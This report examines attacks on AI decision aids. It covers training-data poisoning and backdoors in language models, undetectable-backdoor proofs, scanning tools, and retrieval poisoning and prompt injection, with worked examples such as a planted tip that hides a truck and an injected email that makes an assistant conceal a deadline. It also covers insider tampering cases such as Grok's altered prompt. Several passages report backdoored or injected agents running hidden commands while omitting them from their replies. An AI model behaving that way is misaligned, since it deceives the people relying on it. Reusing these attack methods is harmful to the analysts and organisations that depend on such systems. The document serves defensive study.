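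In one experiment, a language model learned a backdoor only when its training data included clean examples as well as poisoned ones. Clarke and colleagues had a model write lists of numbers while under instructions to answer in German, and used a user's name as the trigger. A second copy of the model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. With 100,000 ordinary number lists added to the training data, it answered in German 72% of the time when the name appeared, and never when the name was absent.

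They offer a simple formula for the share of the behaviour, T, that carries over to new prompts containing the trigger:

T = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to tie the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give T ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises T to about 0.76, while adding unrelated ones (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03. The formula can't explain why a very large number of poisoned examples sometimes worked without any clean data.

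A buyer of training data might train a test model on a supplier's batch alone, find nothing wrong, and still create a backdoor by mixing the batch with clean data of the same kind. Clean data also helps keep a backdoor hidden. *SilentCall* reports that when poisoned examples outnumbered ordinary ones, the planted behaviour stopped depending on the trigger, which would make it much easier to notice. So far, the evidence on diluting poisoned data with clean data comes from a digit reader and two small language models, all trained on poisoned data that the researchers made themselves.

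### Poisoned datasets and checkpoints

Many teams never see the training data because they download a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of a trained model, and perhaps fine-tune it. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft analysis of attacks on coding agents, warns that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can both lead to an attacker's code running on the user's machine. A coding agent is a language model connected to a program that carries out its commands, so a backdoor can make it edit files or run software, whereas a backdoor in a chatbot only produces bad text.

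Syros and colleagues tested such backdoors in two models that anyone can download. The trigger could sit in material that the agent read while working, such as a file, and the planted command then ran in up to 96.2% of trials. The altered models could also outperform the originals on standard tests of usefulness, which would give people a reason to choose them. In *SilentCall*, the trigger was the year 2026 in the agent's system date, so tests with an earlier date would have missed the backdoor.

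The best result, 96.2%, corresponds to the second factor in the formula for a wrong action, the chance that the model errs once the attack has reached it. Syros and colleagues left human intervention out of their study, but they give an example in which an engineer asks the agent to find unfinished tasks in some code. The agent runs the attacker's command alongside the search and mentions only the search in its final reply. An engineer who checks the reply but not the list of commands would have no reason to object.

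Attackers can also plant a backdoor without poisoning the training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a backdoor that researchers created by editing fewer than ten of a model's neurons, the small units that make up a network. The technique, called Lazarus, requires no retraining (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*), so inspecting every training example would not reveal the backdoor.

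### Provenance records and data filtering

A provenance record shows where a dataset or model came from and what has been done to it since. It may include a digital signature, which proves that a file has not changed since a known party signed it, or an "AI bill of materials" that lists the components. These records help a team avoid unknown suppliers and, if a source turns out to be poisoned, identify which of its models are affected. But a supplier can sign a model that is already poisoned, and the signature will still be valid. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, concludes that such mechanisms improve transparency but do not by themselves establish that a model behaves safely.

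These defenses are also not yet routine. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, has introduced signing and automated scanning, but *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) found that few people use them and that no standard integrity check works across platforms. Scanners on such sites mostly look for malicious code that runs when someone loads a model file. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out that they do not examine how the model behaves afterwards.

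Data filtering removes suspicious examples before training. In Souly and colleagues' largest training set, 250 poisoned documents would be about one in 620,000 if all documents were the same length. A filter that caught 90% of poisoned documents and wrongly flagged 1% of good ones (both figures are invented) would flag 225 poisoned documents and about 1.5 million good ones, far too many for people to read.

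The developers could discard all the flagged documents, though, and lose only 1% of their text. That would leave 25 poisoned documents, well below the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor. A mediocre filter may therefore be worth having even when nobody can check its decisions, at least against an attacker who planted only 250 documents. Screening can still fail, because poisoned examples may not look suspicious individually.

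### Scanning a finished model

If the data is unavailable, a team can look for signs of a backdoor in the model itself. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government research agency, funded the TrojAI programme to develop tools for this. From 2020, research teams submitted detectors to a series of rounds run with NIST, where the detectors had to sort unseen models into clean and backdoored ones.

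The two most successful methods were *weight analysis* and *trigger inversion*. Weight analysis checks a model's parameters for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast, but it became less effective as models grew. Trigger inversion searches for a small change that pushes many different inputs towards the same output, since a change that does this unusually well may be the trigger. It takes much more computation than weight analysis and works best when the trigger is small and consistent.

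The table shows the best trigger-inversion scores that Reese and colleagues list for each kind of model. Each score is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Kind of model | Rounds | Best score in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 5 | 0.86–0.93 |
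| Object detectors | 2 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Smaller language models | 5 | 0.92–0.95 |
| Game-playing agents | 2 | 1.00 |
| Android app screening | 1 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic screening | 1 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 |

These results are good, but they somewhat overstate the method's performance because the table covers only rounds in which trigger inversion worked acceptably. The perfect score for large language models also calls for caution, because every backdoor in that round had a fixed trigger and a fixed response, and worked more than 95% of the time. When evaluators tried the four best detectors on 12 language models with less reliable backdoors, performance varied widely and in the worst case fell to roughly chance. A less reliable backdoor may still be enough for an attacker who gets many tries. Detectors for question-answering models held up better, typically losing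 less than 0.05 on weaker backdoors.

Detectors also tended to overfit to a particular round, and a change in training settings could make them less accurate. Some false alarms came from what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, which are shortcuts that a clean model learned by accident, such as associating cows with grass. These alarms can still be useful because an attacker could exploit such shortcuts too. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team.

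Repair methods don't always remove a backdoor once it has been found. One of the programme's better methods for image classifiers left the trigger working 7% of the time while the model kept 96% accuracy on clean images. Reese and colleagues regard complete removal as unsolved, and they describe large language models as a security crisis. The perfect scores in the table are compatible with that description, because the programme left out models with more than about seven billion parameters and got only as far as simple backdoors in language models.

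Newer scanners look for behavior typical of backdoored language models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) identifies three signs. The model's attention, which determines which parts of the input most influence the next word, focuses on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. The model also tends to reproduce fragments of the examples used to poison it, sometimes including the trigger. Finally, part of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, which makes the search easier. The paper's scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot check a model available only as an online service.

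*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a backdoor detection method found 36 of 41 models poisoned to produce fixed outputs and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It did less well when the planted behaviour was writing insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. Even at a rate of 2%, fewer than one alarm in twenty would be real if one downloaded model in 1,000 had a backdoor (a hypothetical figure).

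These results show that scanners can often distinguish a planted behaviour from an ordinary capability before the trigger appears, contrary to the claim in *Model-as-a-Trojan* that nothing can. Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents could spot the odd parameter edits left by its neuron-editing attack. A clean scan is evidence that a model has no backdoor, but it is not a guarantee, and cryptographers have proved that some backdoors cannot be found by any practical test.

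Some scanners show an analyst roughly where to look for a trigger but leave the analyst to find it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on a model whose trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment". The phrases the method ranked first were about deployment, but none of them set off the backdoor.

How well people can use such leads depends heavily on the trigger. In a 2024 competition that Reese and colleagues describe, researchers reconstructed triggers from a backdoored image classifier, and 100 people tried to identify each one from eight options. One TrojAI team's images had the second-best average. With those images, 92% of people recognised a clownfish and 85% a fork, but only 5% recognised a wood-grain texture and 3% an apple. Guessing would have given about 12%.

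## Misleading decision aids through the documents and data they read

A decision aid can give a wrong recommendation even if nobody has tampered with its model or training data. A language model was not trained on this morning's field reports, so a program has to supply them, and anyone who can add a document to them may be able to change the answer. Scanning the model for a backdoor will not reveal this attack, because the model is unmodified.

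### From a question to a recommendation

Many decision aids use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a program looks up documents and a language model writes an answer from them. The program first splits the documents into short passages. A second model, the retriever, turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an analyst asks a question, the retriever turns it into a list of the same length and scores each passage by how well the two lists match, for example by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results:

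score = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₘdₘ

Here q is the question and d is the passage. The program pastes the highest-scoring passages, often about five, into the model's *context*, the text the model reads before it answers. The context also contains the developers' instructions and the question. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) describes a tool of this kind for analysts who compare images with technical manuals hundreds of pages long. The tool finds and explains the relevant parts, and the analyst makes the final decision.

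An attacker can exploit two features of this design. First, the score measures whether a passage is on the subject, so a false report about the right road can score as high as a true one. Second, the instructions and the passages reach the model as one continuous text, and nothing in that text reliably stops the model from following a command in a passage. *Retrieval poisoning* exploits the first feature by planting false content that the model takes as true, and prompt injection exploits the second by planting text that the model treats as an instruction. Either attack succeeds only if the retriever picks the planted passage and that passage then changes the answer.

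### How one planted report changes a ranking

In an invented example, a truck carrying rockets might be hidden at a quarry, a farm or a depot, and the image-analysis cell has one patrol. Its decision aid searches forty reports, including messages from a public tip line, retrieves the five closest to the question and ranks the three places.

| Search result | Without the planted tip | With the planted tip |
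|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drone: truck entered the quarry on Monday | Tip: truck left the quarry for the farm overnight |
| 2 | Villager: heavy engine heard at the quarry | Drone: truck entered the quarry on Monday |
| 3 | Drone: fresh tyre tracks at the farm | Villager: heavy engine heard at the quarry |
| 4 | Ground sensor: no movement at the depot | Drone: fresh tyre tracks at the farm |
| 5 | Patrol: truck still in the quarry on Tuesday at dawn | Ground sensor: no movement at the depot |
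| **Ranking** | Quarry, farm, depot | Farm, quarry, depot |

The tip pushes the patrol's report down to sixth place, so the model never receives the one report that contradicts the tip. The four genuine reports it does receive all fit the false story, so it is reasonable for the model to rank the farm first. The analyst sees the farm at the top, a line explaining that the truck moved overnight, and links to the tip and the report of tyre tracks. Both documents support what the aid attributes to them. The patrol's report is still in the collection, but the analyst has no particular reason to open it.

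With prompt injection, the planted message would contain an instruction for the model to leave out the quarry, and it wouldn't have to mention the truck. If that worked, the analyst would see a list of two places with nothing false in it. Someone who knows the area might challenge the claim that the truck moved, but an omission is harder to catch, for the same reason that a vehicle the detector misses is harder to catch than a false alarm.

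### How often models accept false content

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, gave a small open model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, 100 questions from each of two public question sets, along with five retrieved passages per question. They planted passages supporting a false answer, and a second language model judged whether each reply endorsed it. The results with one planted passage per question were as follows:

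| Defence | HotpotQA questions | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 42% |
| Instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence | 61% | 55% |
| Filtering passages and resolving conflicts between them | 11% | 7% |

The instruction to be cautious made the model endorse more false answers, while filtering prevented most of them. Counting every reply that contained the false answer anywhere would have hidden the benefit of filtering. Dahal and Xiong found 60 such replies on HotpotQA with the filter and 60 without. They then read the 20 replies in which the filter seemed to have introduced the false answer, and 14 of these mentioned it only to question or reject it. Such replies would probably help an analyst, since they show that someone may have planted a claim.

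How well a defence works also depends on how many passages the attacker plants. One detector, which withheld the answer when the retrieval scores looked abnormal, stopped 59 of 60 false answers with one planted passage but none with five, presumably because no passage stood out when most of them were planted. The filter did better than the detector against five planted passages, with the model endorsing the false answer to roughly 3–11% of the questions on which the judge gave a clear verdict.

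Other defences keep planted passages from reaching the model. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) cut the success rate of one attack on a retriever from as much as 90% to 6% or less. *RAGuard* (2026) reports no successful attacks on one question set at poisoning ratios of 10% and 30%, with almost no loss in the retriever's ability to find the right passages. At the 10% ratio, training the retriever to resist planted documents still left 7.2% of attacks successful, and adding a layer of screening reduced this to zero.

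Questions with a single correct answer are easier to defend than military judgements, where honest reports often disagree. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, then replaced some of the facts with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources. Three language models scored the decisions using checklists written by experts in military law. With 40% of the facts replaced, the best model's score for decision quality fell from 0.84 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. Models tended to follow one version of events and ignore the contradiction. Some of the fall must come from losing the true facts that were replaced, and an enemy would struggle to corrupt 40% of a well-run collection.

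### How often models follow planted instructions

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 advanced models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the model take a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the final reply. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A planted marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user sees an ordinary list and misses the deadline.

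The participants made about 272,000 attempts, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers had an advantage because they could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they needed to cause. But even at a 0.5% success rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰).

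Newer models resist prompt injection better. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's safety tests, reports large gains. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, attackers succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. On a more general test, they succeeded 2.0% of the time when allowed 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. If the browser scenarios were a random sample of what attackers might try, zero successes in 129 would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

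Results across many models are less encouraging. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models without added defences, and attackers succeeded in 19.6% of runs. These percentages aren't directly comparable, since some count single attempts and others allow repeated ones, and the attacks differ in difficulty. Dziemian and colleagues also note that attackers who adapt can easily get past defences for which earlier tests had reported 0% attack success. This is a reason to be cautious about the near-perfect results for retrieval defences too.

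The most relevant experiment for a human–machine team tested a decision aid that could take no actions. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) studied language models that help security analysts read logs, the records of activity on a network. An intruder writes part of the log by sending traffic, because the system records the web addresses and usernames the intruder typed. Pandey and Bhujang planted instructions in artificial logs of attacks and asked GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to classify the logs, summarise them or recommend a response.

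| Defence | Average success, all attacks and tasks | Success of the worst attack on undefended summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 96% |
| Tags marking the log fields as untrusted data | 17.3% | 75% |
| Tags and a filter for suspicious words | 13.2% | 27% |
| Tags and a fixed form for the answer | 11.8% | 38% |

Blunt commands to disregard earlier instructions never made the model classify an attack as harmless. Text that imitated a trusted source or the structure of the log was much more effective. In the case with 96% success, the summaries left the attack out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, but never explicitly labelled it harmless. Software that checked summaries for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of these failures, and an analyst who relied on the summary to decide which logs to open might have missed them too.

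### Marking sources and limiting permissions

*Source separation* means marking retrieved text so that the model can distinguish evidence from instructions. It helped Pandey and Bhujang's log reader, but *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) found little benefit against attacks that tamper with the user's task. Marking lowered the attacks' success rate from 23.2% to 22.1% for DeepSeek V3.1 and from 11.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and made no real difference for Kimi K2.5 (17.4% and 17.5%). The marks are part of the text, so they work only to the extent that training has made the model act on them. A plain warning can help even less. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), a warning lowered the estimated chance of at least one successful attack in ten attempts from 99.8% to 99.5%, though the model was very small.

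That paper proposes assuming that the model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions and limiting what happens next. Ordinary software outside the model checks each proposed action against fixed rules, tracks which data came from untrusted sources, and requires a person's approval for risky actions. For example, an assistant that summarises email would not have permission to mark messages as read. This is sounder than a warning because the rules stay in force whatever the model reads, but the paper did not test these layers against a real model.

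The US Army wants similar controls for Project Griffin, a pilot programme in which AI agents would read data from network sensors and act against intruders. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the Army asked companies for a complete record of every action, adjustable confidence thresholds, a switch to stop pending actions within seconds and an "undo" function. An official worried that vulnerable agents would give attackers a new way in. The undo function could restore a connection that an agent had wrongly blocked, but it would not help if the agent failed to block an intruder.

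Limited permissions also don't protect against a misleading summary, because the harm happens when a person acts on what the decision aid wrote. Pandey and Bhujang's aid had no permissions to abuse, and neither did the aid that ranked the farm above the quarry.

### Why a citation does not settle the matter

Many decision aids cite a source for each claim so that the analyst can check it. This catches claims that the model made up, but not claims from a document that an attacker planted, because that document does contain them. In the example, an analyst who clicks on the link finds a tip that the truck moved overnight, which confirms only that somebody sent the tip.

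When a planted document misleads a model, the citation in the answer may point to a different document. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) distinguishes a correct citation, where the source supports the claim, from a faithful one, where the model used that source. Comparing the answer with the documents is not enough to show that a citation is faithful. *CiteShade* (2026) exploits this in an attack on six open models, in which a planted document causes a wrong answer while the citation points to a source the user already trusts. In every case measured, the planted document had the most influence on the answer, and the cited one had none.

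A better check is to remove one document at a time and run the question again. Dahal and Xiong did this with planted passages to see whether the false answer depended on them. With five passages, the check takes five extra runs, and in the example it would show that the farm comes first only because of the tip. But a genuine report that the truck had moved would have the same effect, so the analyst learns which document to verify, not whether it is false. The check can also fail if the attacker plants two tips that agree, because removing either one leaves the other in place.

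The analyst then has to find out who could have written the document and whether anyone saw the same thing independently. A second report does not help if its author got the story from the tip line, because a false tip would make both reports wrong, which would be another common-cause failure.

### Data corruption as a military strategy

Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, argue that the growing use of AI to analyse large amounts of data makes corrupting data a possible military strategy, which could also have serious consequences for civilian data. They begin with reports that the US military uses Maven for tasks including targeting decisions in the conflict with Iran, that Russia, China and Israel are adopting AI decision-support systems, and that Iran has used commercial AI models to find and target US bases. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing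 Down an Old System*, add that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven during Operation Epic Fury.

These reports show that armed forces use AI analysis for important decisions, which gives their enemies a motive to corrupt it. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that compromised or outdated data in these systems can feed directly into decisions. None of the reported events involved an enemy corrupting the data behind a military recommendation, so the argument that enemies will do this is a forecast.

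The reported wartime attacks on data have been physical. According to *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. A later strike hit a data centre in Tehran that held salary records for Iran's armed forces and disrupted their pay. Physical strikes are easy to notice, but corrupted data is useful to an attacker only while it goes undetected, so the absence of public cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried to corrupt data. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) says it is unclear whether the Pentagon has already encountered poisoned AI models in its own systems.

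Articles of War's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* urges the United States to covertly corrupt its adversaries' training data. White (2026), in *Year Ahead 2026*, expects most poisoning of training data to take place before a war begins. Corrupting the reports that a decision aid reads is better suited to a war already under way, because the attacker can tailor the false reports to that day's events. It is also easier to undo. A team that finds a planted report can delete it and query the aid again, whereas a poisoned model may need retraining.

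The accuracy of the forecast depends largely on whether an enemy can get false material into a military collection. Keeping the system off the internet stops strangers from uploading documents, but the collection still takes in drone footage, intercepted calls and accounts from local people. An enemy who suspects someone is listening can stage a phone call without breaking into anything.

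## Insiders who alter a model, its data or its settings

An enemy who wants the image cell to miss a truck can paint the truck's roof or send a false tip, but one of the cell's own administrators can do it by raising the detector's display threshold. Suppose that, of every 100 real vehicles, the detector gives 90 a confidence score above 0.5 and 60 a score above 0.7 (invented figures). Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 removes 30 vehicles from the analyst's screen. A scan of the model will not reveal this change because the model is the same as before, and the change looks sensible because it also cuts false alarms.

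### What each role can change

| Role | What the access allows | Trace it leaves | Mistake it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller | Wrong or missing labels on chosen examples | Labels stored under the labeller's account | A slip, or an honest view of an unclear picture |
| Data engineer | Adding, dropping or duplicating whole batches | Import records and old file versions | A faulty filter |
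| Training engineer | Changes to code, random numbers or parameters | Code history and training logs, if the change went through them | A bug or an unstable training run |
| Deployment administrator | A different model, threshold or set of instructions | Server records, which the administrator may be able to edit | Installing the wrong version |
| Contractor | Any of the above, usually at one stage | Records that the contractor may keep and the client may never see | A misread specification |
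| Operator | Confirming false detections and rejecting true ones | Decisions and times in the display's log | Poor judgement on a busy day |

A labeller has little power over a model but can easily hide sabotage among ordinary mistakes. Suppose a labeller with 10,000 photographs tries to plant a backdoor by leaving 50 trucks with a yellow roof square unboxed. An honest labeller who errs on 2% of photographs would mislabel 200, so 50 extra errors hardly stand out. A supervisor who rechecks a random 2% of the photographs has a 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36% chance of seeing none of the 50, and will probably dismiss the one or two that do turn up as slips. Sorting the errors by type of vehicle would work better than counting them, because honest mistakes don't all involve trucks with the same mark.

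A training engineer can compromise a model without changing the training data. Microsoft researchers, for example, planted a backdoor by editing fewer than ten of a model's neurons. An administrator has the advantage of controlling the records as well as the system. An operator can turn a correct output into a wrong action without altering the model.

### Theft, sabotage and mistakes

Some of the best-known insider cases at AI companies involve theft or spying, which do not alter the model. A federal jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding of economic espionage and of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets (US Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). A judge later overturned the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended to benefit China, but the theft convictions stand (OECD, *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted of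 Stealing AI Trade Secrets; Economic Espionage Charges Overturned*, 2026). Tucker (2026) reported in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* that prosecutors had charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in a conference room. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

Stolen parameters can help an outsider prepare an evasion attack, but the theft leaves the team's model working as before. Theft and sabotage also need different defences. In *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report that researchers responding to the OpenAI case called for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. Such controls mostly limit what people can read, but a saboteur needs permission to change the model, its data or its settings.

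A harmful change may be malicious, careless or made under threat, and the record of the change may look the same in every case. A careless employee will often admit the mistake when asked. A person under threat may hide the change but want a way out, so a confidential channel for reporting pressure could help, though it would not address malice.

A criminal case in Beijing depended on whether an engineer had deleted files carelessly or intentionally. 张 and 张 (2026), in *北京首例破坏人工智能模型刑事案件终审 工程师犯破坏计算机信息系统罪被判刑*, describe the engineer, surnamed Wang, whose department was moving its data to a new computer cluster. The company told staff three times to move their files and warned that they would lose permission to use the old cluster. On 3 September 2024, Wang logged in to the old cluster with a password that still worked, opened another department's folder, entered a command to delete everything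 in it and went home. The command ran for more than 17 hours before operations staff traced it to his computer and stopped it. By then it had deleted 89 terabytes of models and training data, and the company needed nearly 20 days to recover most of them.

Wang said he had deleted the files by mistake, thinking that the company had abandoned the cluster. Prosecutors cited chat messages in which he had offered to train a model for an outside acquaintance on company equipment. They argued that he deleted the files on purpose, to free up disk space for this private work rather than to hurt the other department. The court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and a higher court rejected his appeal in June 2026. The company had announced the end of his access but failed to disable his password.

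### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, in August 2024 for interfering with the training of AI models. Chinese social media users claimed the damage was as high as $10 million, according to Fortune (2024), but ByteDance called that figure greatly exaggerated. The company sued Tian for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million). It claimed that he had tampered with code because he was unhappy with how the team shared out resources, and that the tampering affected a research project but no official projects (TechNode, 2024).

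A court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and forfeit his wages, according to a ruling seen by Bloomberg and described in 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). ByteDance has appealed, and the case was still before the higher court in October 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

That month Tian gave his account in a podcast. Former colleagues replied a day later with a long document, and the two accounts differ widely.

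| Account | What Tian changed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Code for a research project's training runs | June and July 2024 |
| Tian | Another intern's programs, which he stopped or froze | About five times in ten days |
| Former colleagues | Training software and a shared copy of a language model | From March to July 2024 |

Tian admits that he was wrong to interfere. He says in the podcast that the other intern had been shutting down colleagues' programs and that managers did nothing about it (quoted in 杨, 2026, *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”*).

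The colleagues' document, as reported in 快科技's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义 投毒事件受害者发声反驳* (2026), describes tampering that was much harder to notice. It says that training of an image generator kept stalling until one of its developers downloaded a fresh copy of a language model that the generator used. A later check found that someone had altered the copy in the shared folder. Training of a video generator called Goku then began to fail too, with sudden jumps in the loss and unexplained exits, and the same code worked only some of the time. Engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns looking for the cause until they made a breakthrough on 30 July. The document alleges that scripts had replaced parts of the training software and restored the files' dates and permissions, so that the failures looked random.

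These are one side's allegations, as 快科技 points out. 凤凰网科技 found that two of the document's three signatories were joint first authors of the Goku project. This makes the document more likely to be genuine but does not establish who altered the files.

All three accounts describe lost time and computing power, which makes this an attack on availability. None describes corrupted training data or a model with hidden behaviour, although Chinese media call the affair "model poisoning". Engineers expect training runs to fail occasionally and look for a bug first. If the colleagues' dates are right, that expectation helped to hide the tampering for about four months.

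### Grok's changed instructions

Chatbot developers usually begin every conversation with a *system prompt*, a set of instructions on how the model should behave. Anyone who can edit these instructions can change the chatbot's answers within minutes, without retraining the model.

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. One user had asked about a baseball player's salary, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI said that someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. That person had bypassed the company's review of prompt changes, xAI said in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering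 for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI reversed the change, promised further checks and later published Grok's prompts.

Users spotted the problem quickly because the replies were so far off topic. If the edit had affected only answers to questions about South Africa, it might have lasted much longer.

It is still unclear who made the change and why. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved. According to SpaceDaily, one of Grok's replies to a user stated that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic. That reply is weak evidence, because the model had access to the instruction but not to the identity of whoever wrote it. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February (The Decoder, 2025), so either its controls had failed twice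 or the explanation was incomplete.

In July 2025, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI responded by removing a directive from the prompt, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). A user could not tell from the replies alone whether anyone had approved that directive.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

xAI could find the edit because people can read a prompt, but nobody can read a model's parameters in the same way. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved how far a malicious trainer can exploit this. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company keeps a secret key. With the key, it can alter a few insignificant digits in any application so that the model approves it, and the bank cannot discover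 this by testing the model.

An honest training procedure produces a model h, while the malicious one produces a model h̃ and a key. The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient test can tell h̃ from h noticeably better than guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The paper has two main constructions, which differ in how much the tester can see.

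The first assumes a tester who can only submit inputs and see the answers. The trainer adds a signature checker that runs alongside the model and treats one part of each input as a message and another as its digital signature. Only the holder of the secret key can produce a valid signature, though anyone can check one. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the model's answer; otherwise the answer stands. If a random guess were valid once in 2¹²⁸ tries, a tester making a billion guesses a second would need about 10²² years to find a valid signature.

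This construction works for any model, and the proof assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Someone who reads the model's code may notice the signature checker but still can't find an input that triggers it.

The second construction defeats a tester who sees everything, including the parameters and the training data. One version uses a simple kind of network:

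h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

An honest trainer draws gᵢ and bᵢ at random, leaves them fixed and trains only the weights wᵢ. A malicious trainer chooses the gᵢ so that, for a secret key k, every gᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term in the sum changes sign, which reverses the sign of the answer.

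The trainer can plant this backdoor while running the agreed program on the agreed data, by rigging only the random numbers. To tell the rigged numbers from random ones, a tester would have to solve lattice problems, which cryptographers believe are so hard that they use them to protect data against future quantum computers. Unlike with the signature version, anyone who sees an input before and after it is changed to trigger the backdoor can get the key by subtracting one from the other.

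### What the proof does not show about real models

The proof shows that undetectable backdoors can exist, but not whether any deployed model has one. The version that a tester with full access cannot detect applies only to networks with a single hidden layer whose random first-layer weights stay fixed. Engineers normally train every layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether this backdoor would survive such training. They did show that the signature version can survive further training.

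Later work has reduced this gap. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) mentions an extension to arbitrary networks, including language models, but the extension relies on a method of scrambling programs that is still impractical. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) planted backdoors in a large class of deep networks. The resulting models are statistically so close to honestly trained ones that even unlimited computing power would barely help a tester tell them apart. However, the key to these backdoors lets its holder find very different inputs that the network maps to nearly the same output, whereas the 2022 backdoors let an attacker change the answer to almost any input by editing it slightly.

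Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that cryptography does not help an insider who can only corrupt labels. To plant a backdoor, the insider needs a training procedure that can learn to recognise the trigger from labelled examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover the rule behind the trigger. The insider therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

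Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The triggers were lists of 16 numbers that satisfied a secret rule. The easy rule asked whether the number at one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule multiplied all 16 numbers by secret weights, added the results and asked whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the results were as follows (guessing scores 50%):

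| Rule | Backdoored model tells triggers from other lists | Defender recovers the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Hard | 50–51% | 48–51% |

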